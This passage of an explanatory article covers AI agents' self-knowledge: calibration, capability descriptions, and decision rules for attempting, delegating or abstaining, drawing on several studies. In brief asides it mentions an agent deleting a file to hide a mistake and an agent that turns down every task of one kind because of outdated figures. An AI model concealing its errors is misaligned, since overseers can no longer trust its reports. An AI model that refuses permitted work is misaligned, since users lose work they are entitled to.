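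The improvement did not generalize much. After this training, the correlation between predicted and actual results across exam subjects fell from 0.23 to 0.20 for Gemma and from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict details of a single response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved (0.18 to 0.19).

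Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single response leaves traces in the activations that a model can learn to report, whereas a rate across many situations isn't represented in any single pass. A model could then learn the rate only as a separate fact about itself. If this is right, training a model to forecast its performance on individual hypothesis tasks wouldn't necessarily teach it that it is weak at such tasks in general. A developer could still get the overall rate by averaging the individual forecasts.

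### Models that are updated often

Suppose the model in the running example succeeds on 20% of hypothesis tasks, and a developer trains it to report that figure. If the training also raises its success rate to 28%, the report is already eight points too low. More generally, let $r$ be the success rate before training, $r'$ the rate afterwards and $s'$ the rate the trained model states. Then

$$|s' - r'| \le |s' - r| + |r - r'|.$$

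Better training on the old record can shrink the first term on the right, but not the second. The developer has to remeasure the model, and perhaps retrain it on the new figures, until another round no longer changes the success rate. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

Training can change the behavior a model is learning to predict, and how serious this is depends on the training. One study measured a habit of saying "yes", which may shift more easily than an ability. The self-modeling researchers mostly used labels from the model before training, and found no significant difference when they updated the labels during training. But abilities can shift too. Damani and colleagues tried training a model for mathematics on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared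 with 50.9% without the extra step.

Ordinary model updates cause larger errors. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on some research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, so a predictor trained on the March results would have underestimated the October rate by 23 percentage points. Its ranking of tasks might have stayed more accurate than its percentages, unless the new models had improved mainly on the tasks that used to be hard.

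Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward avoids outdated labels during training because it grades each forecast against an attempt by the current model. Damani and colleagues suspect that their method generalized to new tasks partly because the forecasts had to keep up with an improving model. After calibration training ends, forecasts are no longer graded this way, so a later update for coding or style could undo the calibration.

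A separate predictor is easier to maintain. Yax and colleagues put theirs in a small set of added parameters. The network could not answer questions while these were active, but its original weights were unchanged. A developer can retrain such a predictor without altering the original model, though each update still requires newly graded attempts. Yax and colleagues tested their predictors on new kinds of question, but not on new versions of a model. A developer can also skip training and put the latest results in the prompt, where an outdated figure is quick to replace.

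## Writing an accurate capability description for an agent

A capability description is written for an agent and covers what the agent does well and badly, the evidence for those judgments, and the conditions under which they hold. The hard part of writing one is getting figures worth including.

### From tests to figures

The developer should start with the work the agent will get. "Science" is too broad a category, because a model can be good at calculations and bad at proposing hypotheses. "Propose a testable explanation for a puzzling result in cell biology" is about right. Sorting a month of real requests by kind gives better categories than a benchmark's subject headings, and it shows how often each kind comes up. The developer has to decide what counts as success for each kind before running any tests. A hypothesis might count as a success if at least two of three specialists call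 it new and worth testing.

The agent should then take the tests in the setup it will run in, with the same model version, system prompt, tools, time limit and budget. Results from the bare model, or from somebody else's agent built on the same model, describe a different system.

Suppose the model in the running example succeeds on 20% of hypothesis tasks. How much that figure is worth depends on the number of tasks behind it. If a model succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, a standard 95% range for its true rate, the Wilson interval, is

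$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Tasks | Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |

Ten tasks are too few to rule out that the model succeeds half the time. Sixty are enough to be fairly sure that it usually fails, but not to tell a 15% success rate from a 30% one.

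Sixty attempts are also worth less than 60 tasks if many of them repeat the same task, since a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If a developer runs $m$ attempts at each task, and results on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

separate tasks. Ten attempts at each of six tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 11.

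Every figure needs a date, and the developer has to retest after each change of model or tools. Suppose an update takes the model from 12 successes to 20 on 60 hypothesis tasks. If the two rounds used different tasks, a difference that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If they used the same tasks, and the model gained ten successes and lost two, the figure falls to about 4%. Reusing tasks therefore lets the developer detect a change with fewer tasks. Some tasks should still be new each time, in case the old ones are now in the model's training data.

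### Finding the weak spots

A developer who already has a few thousand graded tasks can use a program to look for the model's weaknesses. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns benchmark results into a "weakness profile", a list in ordinary language of things the model does badly. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on a mathematics benchmark's problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on those that apply trigonometry to geometry, a gap that the overall mathematics score doesn't show.

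First, a language model describes the ability each problem requires, without mentioning the problem's content. A second program converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters. It then splits each cluster into smaller ones until it reaches single problems, which produces a tree. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

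To find weaknesses, the program starts at the top of the tree and works down. At each branch, it tests whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold $\tau$ that the developer chose. It reports the branch as a weakness only if the sub-branches with enough problems are also below the threshold. If a model handles the four basic operations well but is bad at algebra overall only because of abstract algebra, the program won't report "algebra". It keeps going down until it reaches the weak part.

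The test accounts for the number of problems in a branch. With a threshold of 50%, 6 right out of 20 is not significantly low at the usual 5% level, but 41 out of 100 is. However, the program runs this test on many branches without correcting for the number of tests, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the weaknesses it reports may be due to chance. Checking each reported weakness on new problems before including it in a description would guard against this.

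Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues invented results for a hypothetical model with weaknesses they had planted. EvalTree recovered those weaknesses better than the two existing methods they compared it with. They also used EvalTree's findings on a real model to choose extra training data, and the model's accuracy on the mathematics benchmark improved 2.5 times as much as it did with data chosen for mathematics in general. This is fairly convincing evidence that the branches mark real weaknesses.

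For an agent, though, a weakness profile is only a starting point, because it is a list of phrases to which the developer has to add the success rates, the conditions and the date. The method groups tasks by the ability they require, so it could miss a weakness that depends on something else, such as running out of time, and it can only find weaknesses in what the benchmark covers. It also works with preferences as well as right answers, so a developer who had readers' verdicts on a few hundred stories could use it to find out which kinds of fiction the model writes poorly.

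### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

An agent will also get tasks that fit none of the developer's categories, and an average score is little help with these. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems. That score doesn't distinguish easy problems in the set from very hard ones, and it poorly predicts even the model's average on other mathematics tests.

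The ADeLe battery, a set of 16,108 test questions, describes tasks and models on the same scales. It uses 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a task can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make tasks hard. A language model reads each question and rates each demand from 0, meaning none, to 5 or more. Fifteen language models answered the questions. Plotting a model's success against the level of each demand gives its ability on that scale.

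Zhou and colleagues' simplest example has four scales. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The task needs a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2, so the model will probably fail, and the developer can see why. In practice, they recommend training a separate predictor on the ratings. That predictor beat others that worked directly from the text of the question, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen.

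Volume, one of the two remaining scales, is useful for anyone writing a capability description. Ten easy sums are no harder to understand than one, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). A developer who saw only the 60% might wrongly conclude that the model was weak at arithmetic, when the sensible response would be to split the work up.

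The other scale, atypicality, rates how unusual a task is. A model may solve a familiar task only because it saw something similar in training.

*Scales++* (2025), which reuses the rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists scales that seem relevant to the running example. A hypothesis task would presumably score high on abstraction, critical thinking and knowledge of natural science, while a story task would score high on verbal expression and modelling other minds. The profile might explain why one model is better at fiction. But none of the scales measures whether an idea is worth pursuing, and the evidence that models are weak at research is strongest there. Zhou and colleagues leave subjective and interactive evaluation for later work. They also tested language models on benchmark questions, and an agent with a search tool and a week to work may have quite different abilities.

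### Cards for people and cards for agents

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents released with a model that describe its intended uses and report its test results, broken down by conditions such as the groups of people it was tested on. AI companies now publish much longer versions for their leading models. They write these for human readers and usually publish them on the day of release, so they can't cover the prompt and tools that another developer adds later. A model card can give that developer a first guess at what the agent can do, but it doesn't replace testing.

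Agents also publish descriptions for one another. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over work. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, its address and a list of skills. A skill has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few example requests. In the protocol's 2025 versions, the part of the card called "capabilities" covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send its answer piece by piece, and not ability in the sense used here.

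An agent can list "scientific hypothesis generation" as a skill whether it succeeds at 2% of such tasks or 90%. The listing is an advertisement written by the party that wants the work. A developer could use a protocol extension to add measured success rates, but other agents would need a way to interpret them, and there would be little reason to trust them unless someone independent had run the tests.

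### What developers tell their models

AI companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and some of these cover the models' abilities. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says that Claude's abilities are already superhuman in some respects and well below the standard of human professionals in others. It also lists knowing the limits of one's expertise as a habit of a conscientious professional.

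This is true but of little use, because it fits every leading model. A model that repeated it would be giving a generic self-description.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps. In 2025 these typically gave the model's name, the date its training data ended and some facts about related products, but no success rates. The name gives the model its version, which the models Variengien tested didn't know, but a new model can't learn from its name how capable it is.

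OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know. However, a model could be open about gaps in its knowledge and still misjudge its abilities.

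The Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as a formal framework for how models should behave, was never meant to measure their capabilities. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" because OpenAI now uses its models in so many settings. A single document for all those models and settings can't include a capability profile of any of them. It can tell a model to be clear about its limits, but a model without accurate information about those limits can't comply. OpenAI acknowledges that current models don't yet fully follow the document.

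Another October change to the Model Spec blurs a distinction that a capability description needs. The earlier version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, and the new one combines them as failures originating with GPT. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and he has a point, because the two need different fixes. If an agent deletes the wrong file because it misread a path, the problem is its ability, and better tests or tools might fix it. But if it deletes the file to hide a mistake, the problem is its conduct, which including a success rate in its prompt won't fix.

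None of these texts gives a model its own measured success rates. For that it depends on whoever builds the agent.

### Whether the information helps

A developer can easily put figures in a prompt, but there is limited evidence on whether they help a model make better predictions.

Barkan and colleagues tested the simplest kind of information, a raw record of results. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result. Throughout, the model could see all earlier events in the sequence. The researchers selected jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 sequences.

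The models varied a lot in what they learned. GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell somewhat, and by the fifth job it accepted about half of the jobs it was offered, the same share as a perfect forecaster would. But every model still predicted more than 50% success at the ninth job. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, barely changed. It rose a little for most models, didn't improve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and fell for several smaller models.

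Eight results are not many, so some of the remaining overconfidence may have been reasonable. Suppose a model starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it as much weight as ten past results. If it then succeeds at four jobs and fails at four, its estimate should fall only to (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. The researchers had also picked the jobs to produce a 50% success rate, which a model couldn't have known at the start. GPT-4.1's overconfidence is harder to justify, because its estimate should have moved at least a bit.

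A written summary might work better than a transcript because the model doesn't have to count the successes and failures itself. According to Barkan and colleagues, Fang and colleagues (2025) put summaries of past successes and failures in the prompt to improve calibration. Barkan and colleagues distinguish that work from their own study of how experience changes a model's decisions.

Blandfort and Pawar found that showing models some of their own past results did little to improve the models' predictions of how they would do on exam subjects. Their own results helped no more than another model's. This suggests that a model may struggle to infer how good it is at law from its results in chemistry. But a capability description normally gives the success rate for the kind of task at hand, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate so far. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether such figures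 improve an agent's predictions on long, open-ended work.

The figures have limited value, even for an agent that uses them perfectly. If the model succeeds on 20% of hypothesis tasks but always predicts 60%, its average Brier score is 0.32. Telling it the true rate halves the score to 0.16, entirely by correcting its average prediction. The model still gives every hypothesis the same probability, so its AUROC stays at 0.5 and its predictions don't show which ones will fail.

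Separate success rates for each kind of work do better than a single overall rate. Suppose a model gets equal numbers of hypothesis and fiction tasks, succeeds on 20% of the hypotheses and 80% of the fiction, and predicts those rates for every task of each kind. If we pair a random success with a random failure, 64% of pairs have a successful story and a failed hypothesis, and the model ranks these correctly. In 32% of pairs, both tasks are the same kind and the predictions tie. The remaining 4% are ranked wrongly. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though the model's predictions don't distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones.

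This is the best argument for dividing work into narrow categories. Each category needs enough test tasks of its own, so the amount of testing required limits how narrow the categories can be.

### A sample description

To cover individual tasks, a description needs both a rate and signs that distinguish likely failures from other tasks. The example below includes some of these signs, and its figures are illustrative.

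| Field | New scientific hypotheses | Persuasive fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose a testable explanation for a puzzling result in cell biology | Write a story of up to 1,000 words from a short brief, for general readers |
| Evidence | 12 successes in 60 tasks (20%; 95% interval 12% to 32%). Success means that at least two of three specialists, reading blind, called the idea new and worth testing | 48 successes in 60 tasks (80%; 95% interval 68% to 88%). Success means that most of 25 readers preferred the story to one by a creative writing graduate |
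| Not tested | Whether the hypotheses are true | Whether the stories change readers' views; anything longer than 1,000 words |
| Conditions | Current model version and system prompt, literature search, one hour, one attempt | Current model version and system prompt, no tools, one draft |
| Date | November 2026. Void after any change of model, prompt or tools, and after February 2027 in any case | The same |
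| Signs of failure | The idea extends a single paper found in the search: 2 of 35 such ideas succeeded, against 10 of 25 others | Nothing earlier in the story prepares for the ending: 9 of 18 such stories succeeded, against 39 of 42 others |
| Recommended action | Draw on several papers. Offer more than one idea, label them as untested, and ask a specialist to review them before anyone plans an experiment | Write the story. Don't judge it against someone else's. If asked whether it will persuade, answer that this is unknown |

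A developer in a hurry might instead write, "You are weak at generating new scientific hypotheses and excellent at persuasive fiction. Take extra care with science."

The short version is vague, though not exactly false. "Weak" might mean 5% or 45%, and "science" might include calculations that current models nearly always get right. An agent that follows it could hedge on routine physics while promising that its story will win over sceptical voters, an effect nobody has measured. The description also has no date, so it could stay in the prompt through three changes of model.

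The "not tested" row does a lot of the work for fiction, because it keeps "readers prefer it" from turning into "it persuades them".

The signs of failure in the hypothesis column help distinguish successes from failures within that category. In these invented figures, checking whether an idea extends a single paper does this with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.5 for the rate alone. A developer who looks for signs after seeing the results will find some by chance, so they need to confirm any sign on new tasks before adding it to the description. The agent can see the single-paper sign only after drafting an idea, so it helps the agent decide what to check or discard, but not whether to start.

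### How a good description goes bad

Performance figures go out of date when the model changes. Developers can retest after each upgrade they know about, but some changes come without much notice. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT record that an update on 10 January 2026 accidentally lowered the "extended" thinking setting of GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For those 25 days, anyone using that setting had a model that did less thinking than the one they had tested. In March, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, existing conversations continued with newer models. Paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. Developers who connect to a model directly can usually keep using a specific version, which avoids most of these surprises.

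An agent probably won't notice that a capability description in its prompt was written for its predecessor, since it would need to know its own version to tell. The program that runs the agent should compare the version named in the description with the one in use, and remove the description if they differ.

If a program can grade the work, the developer can also run a small fixed set of tasks every day. An agent that normally solves 80% of coding tasks will solve 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time, so a score that low is a good reason to investigate. This check catches large drops but misses small ones. If the true rate fell to 70%, the agent would score 12 or lower on only about 23% of days.

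A current test can still measure the wrong thing, as the mismatch between Epoch AI's benchmark index and its staff's ordinary work also showed. Real requests are a much safer source of test tasks than having a model invent them from a description of the work. Blandfort and Pawar tried something close to the invented-task approach, running models on generated scenarios and using the results to predict behaviour in the real evaluations. It was the most expensive of their 15 methods, and the correlation was +0.14 overall and +0.01 for exam subjects. Showing the generator the real questions didn't help (+0.11 and +0.03). The method did work on one evaluation, of misconduct by agents, with a correlation of +0.56.

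The last danger is that the description changes the ability it describes. A model told "you usually fail at this" may search less, settle for its first idea or decline the task. This is plausible, since telling a model to adopt a different identity can change how it acts. The prompt would then cause part of the low success rate, and the next round of tests, run with the same description, would seem to confirm that the description was accurate. Stating a strength could also do harm if it makes the agent skip its checks.

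A developer can test whether a description lowers an agent's success rate by running the same tasks with and without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% success to 10%, each version needs about 200 tasks, which is expensive when specialists have to grade every one. Rewording the description costs nothing and may reduce the risk. For example, "12 of 60 succeeded; ideas that drew on several papers did better" gives the agent something to try, unlike "you are weak at this", which only gives it a reason to give up.

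Declining work causes the same problem more slowly. An agent that turns down every hypothesis task because of last year's figures produces no new results, so its track record can't show that it has improved. The developer can avoid this by still sending it a small share of those tasks, choosing ones where failure would do little harm.

It may also help to withhold the success rates from the agent doing the work. In a system with several agents, the one that assigns tasks needs those rates. The one that writes the hypothesis needs the signs of failure and the instructions, but probably doesn't need to be told that it fails four times out of five.

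## Acting on an estimate of one's own ability

An agent that knows its chance of success still has to decide whether to attempt a task. A 20% chance of a good hypothesis is worth taking if a bad one wastes a minute of a reader's time, but not if it wastes six months of laboratory work.

### The threshold for an attempt

Suppose success gains $R$, failure costs $C$, and declining the task gains and costs nothing. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ gains $pR - (1-p)C$ on average, which is positive when

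$$p > \frac{C}{R+C}.$$

If a success gains as much as a failure loses, the agent should attempt any task it is more likely than not to complete. If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, the agent needs a 90% chance of success. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty for wrong answers that gives the same rule with $R = 1$.

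How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the estimate. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, it gave them a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% worked. Suppose an agent with the same average estimate and success rate gains one point for each working patch it submits and loses one for each broken patch. It expects to gain $0.73 - 0.27 = 0.46$ points per patch, but its actual average is $0.35 - 0.65 = -0.30$.

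Overconfidence doesn't always change the decision. With a threshold below 35%, the agent should submit the patches anyway, and with one above 73% it would hold them back despite its optimism. The error does harm only when the threshold falls between the two figures, which here means that a failure costs between about 0.5 and 2.7 times what a success gains. The loss from a wrong decision is

$$(R+C)\left|\,p - \frac{C}{R+C}\right|,$$

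or $2 \times 0.15 = 0.30$ in the example, so misjudging a task that is close to the threshold costs little.

In the running example, the model succeeds on 80% of fiction tasks, so a story is worth attempting unless a failure would do more than four times as much harm as a success would do good. Its success rate on hypotheses is 20%, so a hypothesis is worth attempting only if a failure would do less than a quarter as much harm as a success would do good. Labelling a hypothesis as untested reduces the harm a bad one does, so even a model that rarely produces good hypotheses can reasonably offer some. A capability description can supply $p$, but the developer or user has to supply $R$ and $C$.

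### Delegating, checking and asking

An agent usually has better alternatives than declining. If the best of them is worth $V$, the threshold for an attempt rises to $(C+V)/(R+C)$. For example, suppose another agent succeeds with probability $q$ and charges a fee $d$, and its successes and failures are worth the same. Delegating is then better than attempting the task when

$$q - p > \frac{d}{R+C}.$$

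If delegating is free, the task should simply go to whichever agent is more likely to succeed.

Now suppose the agent can check its work before submitting it. The check costs $k$, catches a share $s$ of failures and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of good work, and the agent discards whatever the check rejects. The check is worth running when the losses it prevents exceed the good work it throws away plus its own cost:

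$$(1-p)\,sC > p\,fR + k.$$

The agent could also ask a person who can tell for certain whether the work is good. The answer is worth at most the smaller of $pR$ and $(1-p)C$. That limit is highest when $p$ is at the threshold, so an agent should save its questions for close decisions.

The table compares these options for the coding agent, with $R = C = 1$. The following figures are invented. The check costs 0.15, catches 80% of failures and rejects 10% of good patches. The person charges 0.30, and the other agent charges 0.10 and succeeds 60% of the time.

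| Action | Average result the agent expects (73%) | Average result it gets (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Submit without checking | +0.46 | −0.30 |
| Check first | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| Ask a person first | +0.43 | +0.05 |
| Delegate | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the option that looks best at its estimate of 73%, but that option is actually the worst in the table. It uses the same wrong estimate to decide whether to check, ask or delegate, so it skips every precaution that would have helped. Developers therefore have good reason to make some checks compulsory.

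### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested almost exactly this decision in their nine-job experiment, where each accepted job won or lost a dollar. To give every model a 50% chance on each job, they used 271 Python tasks that all their models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They took all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each position with a random task of the right kind. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. Accepting every job would earn nothing on average, as would declining every job, while a model that predicted its own results perfectly would average 50 cents per job.

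The prompt included instructions to maximise profit, to decline any job the models weren't confident about, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 still earned about zero throughout. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth job than on the first. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Since the models' discrimination barely changed, the improvement came mostly from accepting fewer jobs. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable jobs and a share $b$ of the others, its average profit per job is $(a-b)/2$ dollars. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable jobs and 85% of the others earns 5 cents per job. If it raises its confidence threshold and accepts 65% and 35% instead, it earns 15 cents without ranking the jobs any differently. Declining jobs at random would have earned nothing, so the models' estimates must have contained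 useful information from the start.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but that the estimates were too high. To test this, they grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a confidence cut-off in each group. The best cut-offs correctly classified nearly all the decisions.

They also calculated how much each model seemed to value different amounts of money. If a model with $w$ dollars is indifferent to a job at confidence $p$, then

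$$p\,\big[u(w+1) - u(w)\big] = (1-p)\,\big[u(w) - u(w-1)\big],$$

where $u$ is the value it places on its total. For every model, $u$ rose with wealth, as it should for a rational agent. But this result was guaranteed, because the equation makes every step positive as soon as one step is. The consistent cut-offs are the real evidence, and even these are less impressive than they look. The models wrote their estimate and their decision on the same line, with the estimate first, and a model that accepted everything would also have passed.

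The models generally accepted a job only when their confidence was above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. But a model that had learned to discount its own estimates would do the same, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model knows its particular strengths, because a general sense of which Python tasks are hard would be enough to sort jobs that every model solved from jobs that every model failed.

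Barkan and colleagues also point out that better self-prediction would make a misused or misaligned agent more effective.

### When the costs change

A model that always accepts whatever it is fairly sure about would look rational in that experiment, because the stakes never changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% sure.

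The models answered almost everything, however large the penalty for a wrong answer, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Wang and colleagues then had a program make that decision by applying the threshold to the confidence the models had stated. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

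The models' estimates of their own ability were still not a good basis for deciding whether to answer. All ten would have scored higher by declining every question, which scores zero, than by applying the rule to those estimates. Their calibration errors on this exam ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

Moon investigated why stated thresholds have so little effect, using 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, though a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models were mostly responding to the wording, which a developer who saw only the 91% rate might mistake for caution.

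Bad estimates can't fully explain these results, because the models also did poorly when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices in that test scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models seem to do better. According to Moon, four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored below a model that always abstains.

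### Choices without a stated confidence

Researchers can also look only at a model's choices and ignore its stated confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game. A model sees 50 questions and whether a simulated teammate got each one right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. There is no penalty for delegating, so the model should delegate the questions that the teammate is more likely to get right than it is.

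Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions. Many tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, even after he controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3. Correctness is a crude measure of a model's confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of the model's probability across the answer options. The correlation with this measure reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, and newer models generally did better.

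A team can beat both its members only if the model hands over the right questions. If each member gets half the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, a model that kept exactly the questions it could answer would raise the team's score to 75%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member alone.

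Part of the problem was that the models delegated too little. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, and some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. The models also misjudged which questions were hard. Several delegated factual questions more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those.

Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their choices in the game followed their own uncertainty more closely than their stated confidence did, while their stated confidence depended more on how hard the question looked. This is the clearest evidence that models can show more self-knowledge in their actions than in their words. But the result depends on how researchers set up the choice. In a simpler game, where models could either pass or answer and gain or lose a point, their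 choices depended more on how hard they thought the question would be for college-educated people.

A model's choice to search for information can also reveal uncertainty. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which four Qwen3 models could either answer a science question directly or search for outside information first. They chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. If the choice to search is treated as a yes-or-no prediction of failure, that difference is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.68. The coding agents' stated estimates before an attempt scored between 0.53 and 0.64, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive. The study didn't separate knowledge of one's own limits from a general sense of which questions are hard, and some searches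 may have caused the wrong answers by turning up misleading material.

Ye and colleagues' training method suggests a way to improve the choice between searching and answering directly without asking the model for a probability. The model attempts each question several times, with and without searching, and training rewards whichever approach clearly succeeded more often. They trained other abilities at the same time, including how to write search queries, so the improvement in the final results can't be credited to this reward alone.

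### Using tools when none are needed

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that many models behave worse than their own judgement would suggest. Its benchmark has 1,076 tasks. Some need outside tools, such as a live weather service. Others, such as translating a text, need only the model's own abilities, and the rest need both. The researchers first asked each of 18 models which tools a task required, without letting it do the task. Separately, they let the model do the task with tools available and recorded which ones it used.

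On tasks that needed tools, every model identified them almost perfectly, though some then failed to use them. The results for tasks that needed none were much more varied:

| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 59% |
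| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 8% | 45% | 90% |

The models with reasoning showed more self-knowledge in their stated judgments than in their tool use. They often judged correctly that they didn't need a tool, then used one anyway. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B listed tools they didn't need, then often worked without them.

Li and colleagues treat unnecessary tool use as a failure of self-awareness, but the last column suggests that it was often sensible. Seven of the 18 models completed only about 60% of these tasks, and they avoided tools on 32% to 59% of them. The other eleven completed at least 83%, and nine of those avoided tools on 23% or fewer. Other differences between the models could explain this pattern even if the tools didn't help. Still, looking up a fact is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success by more than the cost of the search divided by $R + C$, even if the model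 is already 95% sure of the answer.

### Changing the confidence signal

These experiments show that uncertainty and behaviour go together, but not that one causes the other. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for causation by changing a model's internal confidence signal (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They gave models factual questions with four possible answers and, in some versions, a fifth option to abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they took the difference between the average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions.

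The model normally abstained on 28% of the questions, compared with 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect may not be due to confidence alone. The researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by subtracting the probability of the abstain option from that of the best answer, so the pattern could partly represent a tendency to pick the abstain option. The same problem affects their estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, because their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining.

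Their results for GPT-4o avoid this problem because they measured the model's confidence on a version of each question with no abstain option, then offered the option separately. This confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

GPT-4o used the signal to decide when to abstain, but not very efficiently. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it answered only 43.4% and got 69.1% of those right, although with perfect selection it could have answered that many without an error. It also applied explicit thresholds too cautiously. When it was told to abstain only if its confidence was below 46%, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence.

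Stated confidence also helped predict these decisions, even though it identified correct answers less well than the models' answer probabilities did. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence before learning that they could either show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence ratings in words predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the later decision better in all eight comparisons, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

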